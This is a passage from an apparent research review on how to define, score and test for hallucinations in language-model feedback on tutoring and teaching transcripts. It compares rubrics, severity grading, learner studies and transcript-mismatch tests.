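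The rule suits short factual questions, where people mostly want the answer, but it suits feedback less well. A tutor learns little from knowing only that she scored 1, because she is supposed to act on the explanation. But the list of false details is kept, so someone who prefers another rule can relabel the answers later.

Partial hallucinations were rare in Alansari and Luqman's results. They report the rates as percentages between 0.00% and 0.04%, but 0.01% of 827 answers is less than a tenth of one answer. The numbers must be fractions, which would make the real range 0% to about 4%. The prompt told the models to answer briefly and without details, which left little room to add something false to a true answer. Comments of several sentences would give a model many more chances to do so.

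Wordier models may also add more false details. Claude Opus averaged about 25 words per answer and had partial hallucinations in 3% of its answers, while GPT-5 averaged 8 words and had them in 1%. But Grok 4 had the highest rate, 4%, with answers averaging only 14 words.

Under this rule, an answer can count as partly hallucinated only if its main point is right. Grok 4 got the main point wrong about two-thirds of the time. Among its other answers, about 12% contained a false detail, compared with 4% to 5% for Claude Opus and just over 1% for GPT-5. Grok 4's rate is therefore more than twice Claude Opus's among answers that could qualify, although the printed figures show it as only slightly worse.

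*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), an earlier study of model outputs, used the opposite rule. Annotators marked the smallest stretches of text that would have to change for a response to match its source. A response with even one such stretch counted as hallucinated, and more than a fifth of the responses in every dataset did. Under this rule the invented comment is hallucinated, so two studies that both mark the false words would give it opposite labels.

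Marking words is less precise than it looks. *Enoki* (2026), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations, describes such markings as "often noisy, coarse, and partly intuitive", because annotators frequently mark a whole phrase that contains the error. In the invented comment, one annotator could mark all 13 words of sentence 4, while another could mark only "gave", since changing it to "never gave" would make the sentence true. Both would have found the same error, but the marked share of the sentence would be 100% for the first annotator and 8% for the second.

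Five-point scales offer more room between the extremes, but the points need definitions. *FaithScore* (2023), which evaluates what models write about images, ties each point to the share of hallucinated facts:

| Score | Share of facts that are hallucinated |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 4 | Less than a third |
| 3 | From a third to a half |
| 2 | More than half |
| 1 | All |

The invented comment would score 3, because two of its five claims are hallucinated. The definitions are clear, but they work poorly for short comments. A comment with three or fewer claims can't score 4, because a single hallucinated claim is at least a third of the total. One error therefore drops it from 5 to 3 or lower.

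Jing and colleagues also used a five-point scale, but their scores depend on both the number of errors and the effect on the reader. A summary gets 4 if it has one minor item that can't be verified from the source, and 3 if it has several such items that wouldn't bother the reader. It gets 2 if any of the errors would affect the reader's experience, and 1 if most or all of the content is wrong and would affect that experience. The invented comment would score 2, with or without sentence 5, because a false report that the tutor gave away the answer would matter to the tutor.

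They tested how the score responds to the amount of hallucination. Starting from 51 accurate five-sentence summaries of support conversations, they replaced one sentence at a time with a version that either contradicted the facts or added an outside fact. GPT-4 then graded the results:

| Altered sentences out of five | Average score with contradicted facts | Average score with added facts |
|---|---|---|
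| 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

The first contradiction lowered the score by 1.67 points, the second by 0.97, and the remaining three by only about 0.40 each. That is a sensible way to grade if one false statement is enough to spoil a summary, but a score near 3 then doesn't mean "about half wrong". Summaries with one contradicted sentence averaged 3.23, and those with two sentences that contained added facts averaged 3.15.

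The gap between the two columns comes partly from the rubric. Jing and colleagues deliberately allowed a score of 3 for unverifiable information that is harmless to the reader, so contradicted and unsupported claims got different weights within a single score. A reader who sees only that score can't separate the type of error from its frequency or effect. A newer model than GPT-4 might follow the definitions more closely, but its score would still combine all three.

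*AraHalluEval* (2025), earlier work by the *HalluScore* team, scores each summary separately for overall faithfulness, from 1 to 5, and for density, based on the proportions of correct and incorrect facts. A summary with one serious mistake in twenty facts could then get a low faithfulness rating and a low density score.

The rules also differ in how they respond to padding. In the last column below, the invented comment has six extra sentences of accurate summary, with one claim in each:

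| Scheme | What decides the grade | Invented comment | With six accurate sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FaithScore* | Share of hallucinated claims | 3 | 4 |
| Jing and colleagues | Number of errors and their effect on the reader | 2 | 2 |
| Alansari and Luqman | The main answer | No hallucination, with two details listed | No hallucination, with two details listed |
| *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* | Any hallucinated text | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

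Only the grade based on a share improves, and the tutor gains nothing from the improvement.

### How much weight should an error get?

A count gives every hallucinated claim equal weight, which is clearly wrong if one is a miscount of the tutor's questions and another is a false accusation that she gave away the answer. Asgari and colleagues handled this by grading each error as major or minor. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

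Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements. They also looked for omissions, meaning relevant sentences in the transcript that had no counterpart in the note. The results were:

| Type of error | Total | Major | Major as a share of the total | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
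| Hallucination | 191 | 84 | 44% | 0.19 |
| Omission | 1,712 | 286 | 17% | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But the notes had so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Someone who graded severity only for hallucinations would miss most of the serious errors in these notes. Feedback on a lesson can fail in the same way. For example, it might praise a tutor's questions but never mention that the student left with the wrong answer, an omission that no hallucination score will catch.

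Severity had little to do with how much text was wrong. The researchers were most concerned by the 56 "negation" hallucinations, in which the note denied something relevant from the consultation. In feedback, writing "the tutor did not ask the student to explain" when the tutor did ask changes only a couple of words but reverses the assessment.

After sorting errors into major and minor, the researchers rated the risk from the major hallucinations in more detail. They combined likelihood, from under 1% (very low) to over 90% (very high), with severity, from brief inconvenience for one patient to the deaths of several. This is useful because an error may deserve attention for being very harmful, even if it is rare, or for being common, even if it is mild.

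However, splitting errors by severity leaves small numbers. Between two versions of the prompt, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 in 25 notes, which Asgari and colleagues report as a 75% reduction. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least that unevenly about three times in eight, so the drop could easily be chance. The increase from 4 to 25 major hallucinations when GPT-4 extracted the facts first is far too large to explain that way.

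All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from prompts in the company's product. They had an interest in finding that careful prompting makes the notes safe, and they concluded that their best versions made fewer errors than doctors had in an earlier study. Notes that their own clinicians wrote for comparison had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's.

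Severity grading remains unusual even in medicine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analysed the risk to patients. It also says that reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Without severity grades, nobody can tell how much of that range involves errors that matter. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) have since adapted an engineering method for use on generated clinical text. The method, called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, ranks the ways something can fail by how much they matter.

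Feedback on teaching doesn't involve a diagnosis, so researchers would need their own definition of a major error. They could count a hallucinated claim as major if it would change the score, lead the tutor to change something that was working, or count against her in an appraisal. Sentence 4 of the invented comment meets all three criteria. Sentence 5, about the same mistake in an earlier session, would be minor in most settings, but it could be major if the tutor planned her next lesson around a recurring misconception that didn't exist.

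Combining the grades into a single weighted score requires another arbitrary number like the 0.5. Suppose one system makes two major errors per hundred comments and another makes eight minor ones. If a minor error counts half as much as a major one, the second system is worse, by 4 to 2. If it counts a tenth as much, the first is worse, by 2 to 0.8. The ranking reverses at a weight of one quarter, and we can't determine by measurement whether the right weight is above or below that. Reporting major and minor errors separately lets each school apply its own weights.

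### What happens to people who read the errors

Experiments on learners could in principle show how much weight to give an error. The evidence so far, from students who received feedback or explanations from a model, is mixed.

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 252 learners on an online maths platform. Each learner worked through twelve problems on three topics. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, and another received no feedback. In the third group, half of the pieces of feedback contained errors, and in the fourth, all of them did. Learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson, and the difference between their average scores was their learning gain.

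Accurate feedback led to larger gains than no feedback, as expected, but so did feedback that always contained an error. Learners who received the consistently wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems than those without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. The group with errors in half of its feedback did not show larger gains than the group without feedback.

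The trial doesn't establish that errors are harmless, or that constant errors are better than occasional ones. With about 63 learners in each group, chance could easily explain why one group's advantage reached significance and another's didn't. Another possible explanation is that people who encounter an error every time learn to check everything, while those who encounter one half the time keep trusting what they read. The trial wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

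The label "100% hallucinations" means that every piece of feedback contained an error, not that every statement was false. On Han and colleagues' scale, many of those pieces might score 0.5. The trial varied how often comments contained errors, so we can't use it to compare the damage done by partly and wholly hallucinated comments.

Learners' ratings of the feedback should not be used to decide how much an error matters until a contradiction about usefulness in the published abstract is resolved. According to one sentence, the group with constant errors found the feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but according to another, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. On accuracy, learners who received more errors gave the feedback lower ratings, and those who already knew more maths were better at spotting the bad feedback.

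*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) found much clearer harm. Participants studied a science or technology topic online with a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. Most struggled to detect the errors, even though they had reading materials and the internet, and the errors they missed hurt their learning and their confidence in their ability.

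Learners had on average about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, although they had an incentive to do so, according to a news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but the gap is very large.

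The two studies are consistent if the damage from an error depends mainly on whether the reader notices it. A learner who has just worked through a maths problem has something to compare the feedback with, while a learner new to a topic has much less. The same reasoning suggests that the weight of an error in session feedback should depend on who will read it. A tutor who is wrongly told that she gave away the answer may well remember otherwise, but her supervisor, who wasn't in the session, will probably believe it.

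## Is feedback unrelated to the transcript a hallucination?

A comment can be unhelpful to a tutor without containing a false statement. It may describe a real moment that is irrelevant to the rubric item, offer advice that would fit any session, or recommend something the tutor already did. Some definitions of hallucination include such comments. Relevance is better scored separately, because many feedback comments on classroom transcripts have been rated irrelevant but faithful.

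### Four comments on the fractions session

Suppose a model wrote these comments on the fractions session, under the rubric item about reacting to errors:

| Comment | Problem | Checked against the transcript | Bears on the rubric item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student got upset about the mistake, and the tutor changed the subject. | The events never happened | Hallucinated (no line shows the student upset, and the tutor stays on the problem) | Yes |
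| The tutor began by asking for three quarters plus one eighth. | Real event, wrong rubric item | Supported (line 1) | No |
| When a student makes a mistake, wait a few seconds before you speak. | Fits any session | No claim to check | Yes |
| Next time, ask whether the student's answer is bigger or smaller than three quarters. | The tutor already did it | Implied claim contradicted (line 3) | Yes |

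The comment about the upset student is plainly a hallucination. The other three are open to argument.

The comment could be called a hallucination because the model puts the tutor's opening question under "reacting to errors", presenting it as evidence about errors when it isn't. But the statement itself is true, and a rater needs the rubric to see what is wrong with it. A developer would also fix it differently, by clarifying the rubric item in the prompt, which would do little to stop a model from inventing events.

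A tutor who reads "wait a few seconds" will probably assume that something in the session prompted the advice. If the model would have written the same sentence about any transcript, the tutor has been misled, much as she would be by an invented event. But the same argument would apply to human coaches, who give many tutors the same advice because many need it. A rater also can't tell from one comment whether the transcript prompted it.

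The advice to compare the answer with three quarters comes closest to a hallucination, because "next time" implies that the tutor didn't ask this time. "Keep asking" would be accurate, and "ask more often" might be good advice for a tutor who asked only once. A sensible rule is to count redundant advice as a hallucination only if it states or implies that the tutor didn't do something they did, and to record the redundancy either way.

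### What two maths teachers found

Early evidence that feedback can have one of these qualities without another comes from school maths lessons. Wang and Demszky (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, gave GPT-3.5 transcripts of US fourth- and fifth-grade lessons recorded between 2010 and 2013. Expert observers had already scored videos of the lessons with two instruments. The researchers used three items, including behaviour management, from the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which covers teaching in general. They also used four items, including how well the teacher deals with students' errors, from Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI), which is specific to maths.

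The researchers took 18 lesson segments for each instrument, each 15 minutes long for CLASS and 7.5 minutes for MQI. For every item, they asked the model for up to five good examples of the teacher's practice and up to five bad examples or missed opportunities, each with a line number and a reason. They sampled two of each kind, for a total of 504 responses (216 for CLASS and 288 for MQI). They also asked the model for ways to get students to reason more, and sampled 36 of those suggestions.

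Two maths teachers divided the responses between them. One had decades of experience as an instructional coach, and the other had taught maths for six years. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to three questions about each highlight or missed opportunity:

| Question | "No" for CLASS | "No" for MQI |
|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant to the item? | 35% | 55% |
| Does it interpret the events in the transcript accurately (faithfulness)? | 22% | 29% |
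| Does it go beyond restating what happened (insight)? | 51% | 71% |

Irrelevance was much more common than unfaithfulness. For MQI, 55% of responses were irrelevant and 29% were unfaithful, so at least 26% were irrelevant but faithful. The equivalent minimum for CLASS is 13%. If the researchers had counted irrelevance as hallucination, their MQI hallucination rate would have been between 55% and 84% instead of 29%.

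In one of the printed responses, GPT-3.5 was asked for bad examples of behaviour management. It picked the teacher's remark "We're doing something different now" and criticised the abrupt change of topic. The remark is in the transcript, but changing topic has little to do with managing behaviour. The teacher's instruction in the same turn to look up and pay attention is much more relevant.

The teachers again judged the 36 suggestions on relevance and faithfulness, and also on whether they were easy to act on and whether they were new. Most did well on the first three criteria, but 82% suggested something the teacher was already doing in the transcript.

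The raters accepted most suggestions as faithful but marked most of them as redundant. They evidently judged how the model described the lesson and ignored the implication that the teacher had failed to do something. If they had counted that implication, many of those suggestions would have been classified as hallucinations, though how many depends on the wording of each.

The 82% is based on few cases. It is probably 31 of 38 ratings, since no whole number out of 36 suggestions gives 82% and both teachers rated two of them. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 67% to 91%, so redundancy would still be the usual result. Because the teachers disagreed fairly often when they rated the same response, the other percentages are also approximate, and like the 82%, they don't describe current models.

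### Did the scores depend on the transcript?

Wang and Demszky also had GPT-3.5 score 100 segments on the same seven items and compared its scores with the observers'. They tried three prompts: a short description of the item, the same description with an explanation of low, middle and high scores, and a version that asked for reasoning first. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Of the 21 combinations of item and prompt, 17 gave a correlation between −0.11 and 0.12.

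The model tended to give an item the same score whatever the lesson. On most MQI items it usually gave 2 out of 3, and on the item about dealing with students' errors it usually gave the maximum. Changing the prompt made little difference. Wang and Demszky inferred that the scores depended on the item's description, not on the evidence in the transcript. A model can produce a plausible 2 for "mathematical explanations" from the wording of the question alone.

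This argument is persuasive for most items but too strong for behaviour management, where the simplest prompt gave a correlation of 0.35. Scores unrelated to the transcript would very rarely reach that by chance on 100 segments, even in 21 attempts. The low correlations are also weaker evidence than the repeated scores, because the observers had watched video while the model had only the transcript. Some disagreement was therefore likely even if the model used all of it.

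Newer models' scores clearly do respond to the session. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, had ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro assess 12 medical students, each interviewing an actor who played a patient with chest pain. On 55 yes-or-no items about whether the student obtained a piece of information, each model's kappa with a physician was 0.89. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum.)

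A model could get some of that agreement by crediting every student with the questions students usually ask. But the models' totals for each student also agreed closely with the physician's, which wouldn't happen if the models gave every student the same marks. Kappa was lower, at 0.62 and 0.64, on 19 items about how the student explained the diagnosis and plan.

Therapy and counselling sessions provide further evidence. Pillai and colleagues used a model to score 102 sessions from a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy and a supportive alternative. The scores distinguished the two treatments, and the therapist's personal style can't explain the difference because the same therapist delivered both. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) combined model scores with a few nonverbal measures and found a correlation of 0.53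 with experts' overall impressions. Most of the useful information came from the transcripts.

### Rubrics that separate relevance from accuracy

Even when a score depends on the transcript, the comment that comes with it can be unfaithful, and recent studies rarely check for this. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a faithfulness rate for written feedback on session transcripts, so there seem to be no recent figures to compare with the 22% and 29% from GPT-3.5 in 2023.

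Nolan and Burke come close, since they describe the models' written feedback as accurate. Their reviewers were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and one person. The printed instruction described the documents as containing feedback from two raters and asked for a comparison, but didn't mention the transcripts. A reviewer who had only the feedback could notice that the two raters disagreed, but couldn't catch an event that both had invented. Pillai and colleagues had experts compare therapy feedback on clarity and how easily a therapist could act on it, neither of which requires the feedback to be true.

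In *Ambient Listening Devices as a Feedback Tool in the Simulated Learning Environment*, learners rated AI feedback on their own encounters with simulated patients. Using a rubric, they judged whether the suggestion related to the behaviour described. This is a useful test of relevance, but it can miss hallucination because a suggestion can relate to behaviour that the model made up. All ten learners gave the maximum rating on every question, so the ratings can't distinguish good feedback from bad.

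Rubrics for feedback on written work separate the qualities more carefully. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, trained models to give essay feedback three scores:

- **Specificity:** how many of the feedback's sentences refer to the essay, combined with how much of the essay they cover.
- **Validity:** whether the feedback fits the rubric's description of the score the essay received.
- **Helpfulness:** whether the student could act on it.

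General advice would get a low specificity score, and a comment that misjudges the level of the work would get a low validity score. But neither score directly tests whether the feedback is true. The training data for specificity rewarded feedback for quoting the essay, even if the feedback then misdescribed the passage, and the validity scorer isn't given the essay. A rater of session feedback would need a fourth score for faithfulness.

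An older comparison shows why accuracy and relevance to the rubric need separate scores. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, describe a 2024 study by Steiss and colleagues that compared feedback from GPT-3.5 and 16 educators on 200 school essays. The educators' feedback was more accurate, but GPT-3.5's followed the rubric more closely. Both differences were modest, but a single quality score would not have shown that they went in opposite directions.

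One new rubric, which Chen and colleagues wrote for feedback on short programming answers, does not make the distinction. It rewards feedback for acknowledging what is right, identifying at least one flaw, giving usable guidance, not revealing the answer and sounding conversational. None of these criteria measures whether everything in the feedback is accurate or relevant.

### Checking that a critique stays on the question

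Software can catch some irrelevant feedback without a rater. In *Be My Tutor*, models learn by criticising each other's answers to science questions. In one of its examples of "feedback hallucination", the question was about the frequency of a damped oscillator, a vibrating system that gradually loses energy, but the critique discussed the density and stability of materials.

The researchers dealt with this by changing the prompt. The model acting as tutor first has to name a technical term of one to three words, copied exactly from the question, and then write a critique of three to five sentences. Software discards the critique if the term isn't in the question, if the term is generic, such as "problem" or "answer", or if the model names no term. It kept 72.8% of critiques in the first round of training and 74.6% in the last. About 2.5% named a term that didn't appear in the question.

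The software checks only the named term, so that 2.5% is not a hallucination rate. A model could name "damped oscillator", then write about the density of materials, and still pass. Even a single non-generic word from the term is enough to pass. The software also doesn't compare the critique with the answer it criticises, so the critique could object to a step that the other model never took.

The check would work even less well on a transcript. In the invented session, "eighths" appears in line 7, so a comment anchored to that word would pass even if it also claimed that the tutor gave the answer. A faithful comment anchored to "fractions" would fail, because nobody in the excerpt uses the word. In a transcript of a full lesson, almost any term a maths teacher might use would appear somewhere.

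A critique that stays on the question can also do harm. One question in *Be My Tutor* concerned how a compound divides between fatty and watery surroundings. The critique put too much weight on one part of the molecule, and the model that received it switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The paper has a separate safeguard for this, which stops a tutor model from giving critiques for a round if its test scores fall too far behind the better model's. Critiques from models that failed this check turned right answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as critiques from models that passed.

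### Pairing comments with the wrong transcript

A mismatch test measures whether feedback depends on the session. Researchers pair each comment with the transcript of a different session, and human or model raters judge the pair without knowing about the swap. Faithfulness scores should fall sharply compared with the correct pairs. If they hardly change, either the comments are general enough to fit any session or the raters aren't checking them against the transcript.

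If the transcript were about percentages instead, it would not support any of sentences 1 to 4 of the invented comment. The advice in sentence 6 would fit as well as before, which shows that it is general without relying on anyone's judgment of how it sounds.

No published study appears to have run a mismatch test on feedback about session transcripts, but researchers have run versions of it on feedback about written work. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 review thousands of scientific papers and counted how many of its points matched a human reviewer's. They then shuffled GPT-4's reviews among papers from the same journal and subject category. Generic reviews would have matched just as often after the shuffle, but the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for the *Nature* family of journals. A similar shuffle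 of reviews for papers at a machine-learning conference reduced it from 39.23% to 3.91%.

Those results rule out purely generic reviews, but the test was fairly easy because two papers in the same category usually study different things. Comments on tutoring would need a harder test, since two sessions on adding fractions share much of their vocabulary and many of their events.

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2024), in *Grammatical Error Feedback*, built one for feedback on English learners' essays. They made five versions of each essay, from the original to one with every error corrected, so that the topic was always the same. GPT-4o wrote feedback on each version. In one form of the test, GPT-4o then had to match a list of the errors in one version with the right feedback out of five, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

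| How GPT-4o wrote the feedback | Matched when the list included the learner's wrong words | Matched when the list gave only the types of error |
|---|---|---|
| With a human-corrected version of the essay | 73.20% | 65.80% |
| From the essay alone | 43.13% | 28.20% |

Feedback written from the essay alone did fairly well at first, but it barely beat guessing after the researchers removed the words it shared with the essay, so much of its earlier success came from shared vocabulary. In a tutoring study, names, numbers and topics could reveal the match in the same way. The best wrong transcript to compare against would come from the same tutor, teaching the same topic, with a similar score.

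The most recent test of this kind used handwritten maths exams. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash write feedback on 442 answers to one trigonometry question. They then showed the same model each answer with the feedback written for it and feedback written for other students' answers. The model picked the right feedback 95.9% of the time from two candidates and 89.6% from five. Most mistakes involved near-identical, almost complete solutions.

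Models sometimes prefer their own writing, but Schaus and Ronval point out that this couldn't help Gemini pick the right candidate, since it had written all of them. Shared misreadings are a bigger worry. If Gemini misread a minus sign when writing the feedback, it might misread the sign again as judge and find that the feedback fits perfectly. The wrong candidates were also chosen at random, so many of them probably described quite different mistakes.

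Even a perfect result would not show that feedback is faithful. The test measures only specificity, which Schaus and Ronval call a "necessary condition" for usefulness. The false claim that the tutor gave the answer "seven eighths" would match the fractions session more readily than most true comments, because it mentions the right number. One false sentence among four true ones would hardly affect the match.

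Changing one event in the source is a better way to catch such errors. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) deliberately altered essays and had GPT-4 Turbo write feedback on both versions. Three annotators then judged whether they could detect the alteration from the feedback alone. Similarly, a researcher could rewrite the end of the fractions session so that the tutor does give the answer. If the model's comment stays the same, the model isn't tracking who said what.

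Raters need testing as well as models. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), two human raters judged 51 of 64 pieces of physics feedback correct. Students who received incorrect feedback didn't rate its correctness significantly lower than students who received correct feedback did. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a real difference, but a high rating from the recipient is poor evidence of accuracy. Adding a few deliberately mismatched comments to each batch would show whether raters are reading the transcript.

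Mismatches can also show whether raters really separate faithfulness from relevance. The researcher swaps either the transcript or the rubric item and keeps the comment the same:

| What changes | Faithfulness score | Relevance to the rubric item |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | Should fall sharply | Should stay about the same |
| The rubric item | Should stay about the same | Should fall sharply |

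Chu and colleagues did something similar to train their validity scorer, pairing feedback with the rubric's description of the wrong score level.

If both scores fall after either swap, the rater is giving two scores for one general impression. That could easily happen with a language model as the rater. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) examined 25 models that score essays on several criteria. Adjusting a model's internal signal for one criterion shifted its scores generally, not just on that criterion. These were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and the human ratings may also have blurred the criteria together. A model built to follow a rubric might do better, and the two swaps would test that.

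## Why are some claims hard to check against a transcript?

Swapping transcripts can show whether raters check comments at all, but even careful raters will find some claims hard to check. They can check "the student first answered four twelfths" by reading line 2 of the fractions session, but to check "the tutor never praised effort" they have to read every line. "The tutor was impatient" is harder to check from text because it depends on how she sounded. If speech-recognition software made errors in the transcript, a comment can match the transcript and still be false.

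### Claims that something never happened

A single line can confirm that a tutor praised effort, but a rater has to read the whole session to confirm that she never did. *Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026) describes AI tools that analyse recordings of a university thermodynamics course, where a full lecture came to between 458 and 733 short segments. If the lecturer asked students to explain their reasoning only once, a rater who skipped a random tenth of the segments would have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly confirming that it never happened.

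The rater also has to know what would count as a counterexample. In the fractions session, the only line that might be praise for effort is "Good, you caught that yourself" (line 7). The claim "the tutor never praised effort" is contradicted if the rubric accepts that line as praise for effort, and supported if it doesn't. Raters should therefore write down what counts before they start, then list every candidate line and decide on each one. Searching for words such as "proud" may quickly turn up a counterexample, but finding nothing proves little, because tutors can praise effort in words nobody thought to search for.

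A claim that something is missing is harder to check when its wording is vague. Jia and colleagues give the example "Your work is missing a test plan", which is false if the student's report has a test plan. But they also gave the label "intrinsic hallucination" to a comment that it was "not clear what the changes are" in a report that listed the changes without much detail. Another rater could reasonably have read that comment as a complaint about the lack of detail, which would make it a judgement rather than a false claim.

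A claim that something "never" happened also needs a time span. Wang and Demszky gave their model only short segments of 45-to-60-minute lessons. A comment that the teacher never asked for an explanation could be faithful to the segment, but the teacher would probably take it to mean the whole lesson.

Some transcripts leave out whole activities. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) examined how students in a US eighth-grade maths class talked to each other, so its transcripts omitted the whole-class discussions. The teacher regularly held these discussions, but a rater checking the claim "the class never discussed its answers together" could report only that the transcripts contain no counterexample.

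### The negative self-talk that never occurred

A claim that something didn't happen can also wrongly assume that something else did. In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote that a tutor "did not respond to negative self-talk". There had been no negative self-talk, so the remark was literally true, but the coder still marked it as a hallucination.

Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. One way to test for it is to reverse the sentence and see whether the assumption remains. "The tutor responded to negative self-talk" still assumes that there was some. A rater who checks only the literal statement would accept GPT-3.5's sentence for every session without negative self-talk.

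The comment could be called a hallucination because it would lead readers to a false conclusion. The tutor would try to remember a moment she had missed, and a supervisor would probably believe there had been one. An accurate comment would have been that the student did not engage in negative self-talk, so the rubric item did not apply.

However, the model may only have been filling in a checklist. Han and colleagues' Tree of Thoughts prompt told it to give a score of 0 if the tutor showed no evidence of a skill, even if the tutor had no occasion to use it. Under that rule, "did not respond" could mean "no evidence found". But Han and colleagues don't report which prompt produced the sentence.

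They also explain the label by saying that the model implied the tutor "intentionally did not respond", but the sentence contains nothing about intention. If raters may count anything they think a sentence implies, the hallucination rate will depend on how suspicious the raters are.

The label is still right for feedback that a tutor will read, because the presupposition is false whatever the tutor intended. A workable rule is to count only what is assumed in both the sentence and its negation, which includes the negative self-talk but not the intention.

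To apply the rule, a rater splits the sentence into two claims: the student used negative self-talk, and the tutor did not respond to it. The rater checks the claim about the student first. If no line supports it, the rater marks a false presupposition and gives no credit for the second claim, even though it is literally true. If the transcript has gaps, the self-talk is unsupported rather than contradicted, because it could have occurred in one of them.

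False presuppositions should be counted separately because they may be easy to fix. Adding "not applicable" to the prompt could remove many of them and still leave the model just as likely to invent a conversation.

### Bad judgements about real events

A model can also report an event accurately but misjudge it. *AI-enhanced coaching* (Hill, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Hill asked ChatGPT 5.1 for feedback on three maths lessons of low, medium and high quality. Two experts had rated the lessons with MQI, the maths instrument that Hill helped to develop and that Wang and Demszky also used.

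ChatGPT's analysis agreed with the researchers' on the weakest lesson and mostly agreed on the middle one. It differed most on the best lesson, in which students chose suitable graphs for small sets of data. Some tasks had several correct answers, and ChatGPT marked the teacher down for accepting more than one. It also wrote that the lesson "drifted", apparently referring to times when pairs of students had rich discussions about the maths.

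The teacher really did accept several answers. Whether the criticism is a hallucination or an incorrect assessment depends on how the model words it:

| Possible comment | What the rater checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher accepted several answers. | The transcript | Faithful |
| The teacher accepted wrong answers. | The transcript and the maths | Contradicted, if the transcript includes the tasks and answers |
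| Accepting several answers confused the students. | Whether any student showed confusion | Hallucinated, if no line shows it |
| Accepting several answers was a weakness. | The rubric | Faithful about the event, but an incorrect assessment |

Hill and colleagues describe the criticism without quoting it, so it could belong in any of the last three rows. A bad judgement about a real event is incorrect, but it is a hallucination only if the comment also invents a fact to support the judgement.

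ChatGPT then offered to analyse the lesson using MQI. The result was closer to the researchers' view, but even with a good rubric, ChatGPT underrated the lesson, harshly in places, and still treated legitimate solution methods as a source of confusion.

Hill and colleagues informally tested ChatGPT on three lessons, and they warn that it can answer the same prompt very differently each time. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The results also reflect the researchers' own preferences. For the middle lesson, ChatGPT suggested teaching students to convert a percentage to a decimal by moving the decimal point two places left. The researchers preferred an explanation of why the two forms express the same value, and a transcript can't settle that disagreement about teaching.

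Confusion is particularly easy to misread. Furst and Venkateshwaran used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to look for moments of confusion in lectures, and it sometimes flagged ordinary rephrasing. A lecturer who explains an idea again may have noticed puzzled faces, or may think a second explanation helps.

Claims about warmth, intention and engagement have the same problem. In the fractions session, "Why can't it be right?" (line 5) could be curious or impatient. A rater can confirm that the tutor asked for a reason, but nothing in the transcript shows that the tutor was impatient. The best procedure is to separate the event from the interpretation, check the event, and then look for another interpretation that fits the same words. If there is one, the original interpretation should not be stated as fact.

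Wang and Demszky suggest making models more cautious about such inferences. They point out that the "true" interpretation isn't obvious in feedback to teachers, because human observers may disagree about what a teacher intended.

### Asking the people who spoke

Speakers know things about what they said that raters can't find in a transcript. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each sentence that students spoke during group work, then asked four students to check the labels on their own talk.

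The students agreed with most labels but had some good objections. While working on a problem, one student, Ximena, said, "Math pisses me off." GPT-5.1 labelled this as off-task. Ximena replied that she was talking about maths, "but not in a good way". Another student, Diego, told his partner, "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason." GPT-5.1 labelled this as both a claim and a disagreement, but Diego explained that he was only guessing.

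The "claim" label may have been correct under the researchers' definition, which includes conjectures. It could still lead to misleading feedback, because a teacher who read that Diego "claimed the answer was 28" would think he was sure. Raters therefore need to check the wording of the final comment even when the label is correct.

A student's account isn't decisive either, because Ximena checked her labels a few weeks after the lesson and any student has a reason to deny being off-task. But if the student's explanation fits the words, a rater has good grounds to treat the model's reading as uncertain.

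Agreement from other models is weaker evidence. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts from the same collection of maths lessons that Wang and Demszky used. The models agreed with each other more than with human experts. The experts had watched videos of the lessons, which may explain part of the difference. But because none of the models had seen the videos, they could easily share a misreading.

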